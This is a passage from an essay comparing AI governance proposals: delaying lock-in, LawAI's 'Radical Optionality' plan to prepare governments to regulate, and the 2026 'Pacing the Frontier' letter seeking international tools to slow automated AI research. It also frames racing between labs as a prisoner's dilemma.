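- *Convergence.* Any reasonably good civilisation might discover what is best and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might discover it and not care, or avoid arguments that could change his mind.
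- *A limit to value.* A world of a hundred billion happy people may already be close to the best possible. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad things can be, since ten times as much torture seems about ten times as bad. Futures could therefore still differ enormously.
- *The best being far better than the rest.* If the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as any other, everything else is close to worthless by comparison. The paper leaves open whether this is true.

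Even if it is true, different groups may divide the universe's resources. If a group that puts them to the best use controls 30%, the future has about 30% of its possible value, an outcome between catastrophe and triumph. A small change in that group's share would then matter a great deal.

The paper concludes that people should also try to delay lock-in or improve its results. To delay it, countries could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, and make treaties on space and the rights of digital minds expire unless members renew them. To improve the results, they could make sure that no single country or company controls the institutions that govern AGI. These measures mostly keep decisions open. The paper also suggests that responsible and humble people should design any permanent institutions. This is harder to apply because somebody has to choose those people, and would-be dictators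 also consider themselves responsible.

### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI focus on the next few years. According to LawAI's announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026), they aim to preserve democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about AI as circumstances change. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that the institutions for this take years to build.

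In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most advanced models, and independent auditors would check the reports. The law would protect employees who warn officials of serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves and help companies protect their models from foreign spies. The burden on companies could be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that one American reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

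They also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than \$100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version apparently cost less than \$6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas a regulator could have revised it much sooner.

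For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have repealed the ban or replaced the state laws with national ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

Their most radical claim is that governments should be willing to commit almost unlimited money and political capital to this. They argue that the stakes justify a measure even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. With a 5% chance of success, a \$1 billion programme is worthwhile if success is worth more than \$20 billion, which is small compared with the value of an industrial revolution. But this reasoning would justify almost any programme, so it gives little help in choosing between them. Political capital is also limited, so using it on one measure leaves less for the next.

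A larger difficulty is that preparation does not stop AI from spreading. Winter and Bullock mainly address the early part of Collingridge's dilemma, when people know too little about a technology, rather than the later part, when it is entrenched. Better information could still shorten the delay before anyone acts, as monitoring did for the town with the faulty dam.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the danger that governments will abuse these powers, so they leave out wider emergency powers and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Most of their proposals give a government information and staff, which are less useful for oppression than the power to seize a company. An ordinary law could also undo nearly all of the proposals.

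### The means to slow down

An agency that knows when AI development should slow down still needs a way to slow it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about this need, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Zvi Mowshowitz later counted 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

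The signers of a letter that Manton Reece (2026) quotes on his blog ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AIs carry out. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to use that option now. In terms of option value, they want to secure an option that they may never use.

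Governments can already hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. But stopping one company's release does not slow other companies, whether at home or abroad. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the signers' argument that no company or country can slow things down alone.

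Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the underlying problem in its headline. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, with these payoffs to the first:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. Sweden's drivers had no incentive to ignore the switch once the date was fixed, but AI companies would need an agreement with inspections and penalties. If a company caught breaking the agreement loses 4, cheating is worth less than 3 on average once the chance of detection is above 25%. Governments would have to impose the penalty, and detection would require technical tools. Both are difficult because automated research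 takes place in private data centres in several countries.

Like the other proposals, the letter leaves some decisions open, could close others off and gives somebody the power to decide.

| Proposal | What it keeps open | What it closes off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Which values guide the distant future | Settling space and other irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries | A power able to restrain every country |
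| Viatopia by short pauses | How long to pause, and what comes next | The most advanced AI development, a month at a time | At first, the leading AI country |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Who gets space, and what rights digital minds have | Early permanent claims | Countries that sign and renew the treaties |
| *Radical Optionality* | Whether and how to regulate AI | For now, heavy regulation and broad bans on state laws | Elected governments and their agencies |
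| *Pacing the Frontier* | Whether and when to slow AI down | Nothing yet, but racing ahead if governments use the tools | Not settled, though the US would have a large part |

Fortune calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which probably made the letter easier for employees of rival companies to sign. The letter also leaves open the question Hanson raised about the long reflection. Inspectors who can find and stop unauthorised AI work anywhere in the world could enforce a permanent constitution as well as a temporary pause, since the second of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's four steps requires a way to stop people from building disloyal AIs. The danger would be smaller if several countries shared control of the inspections, and if the inspectors' authority ended on a fixed date unless someone other than the inspectors renewed it.
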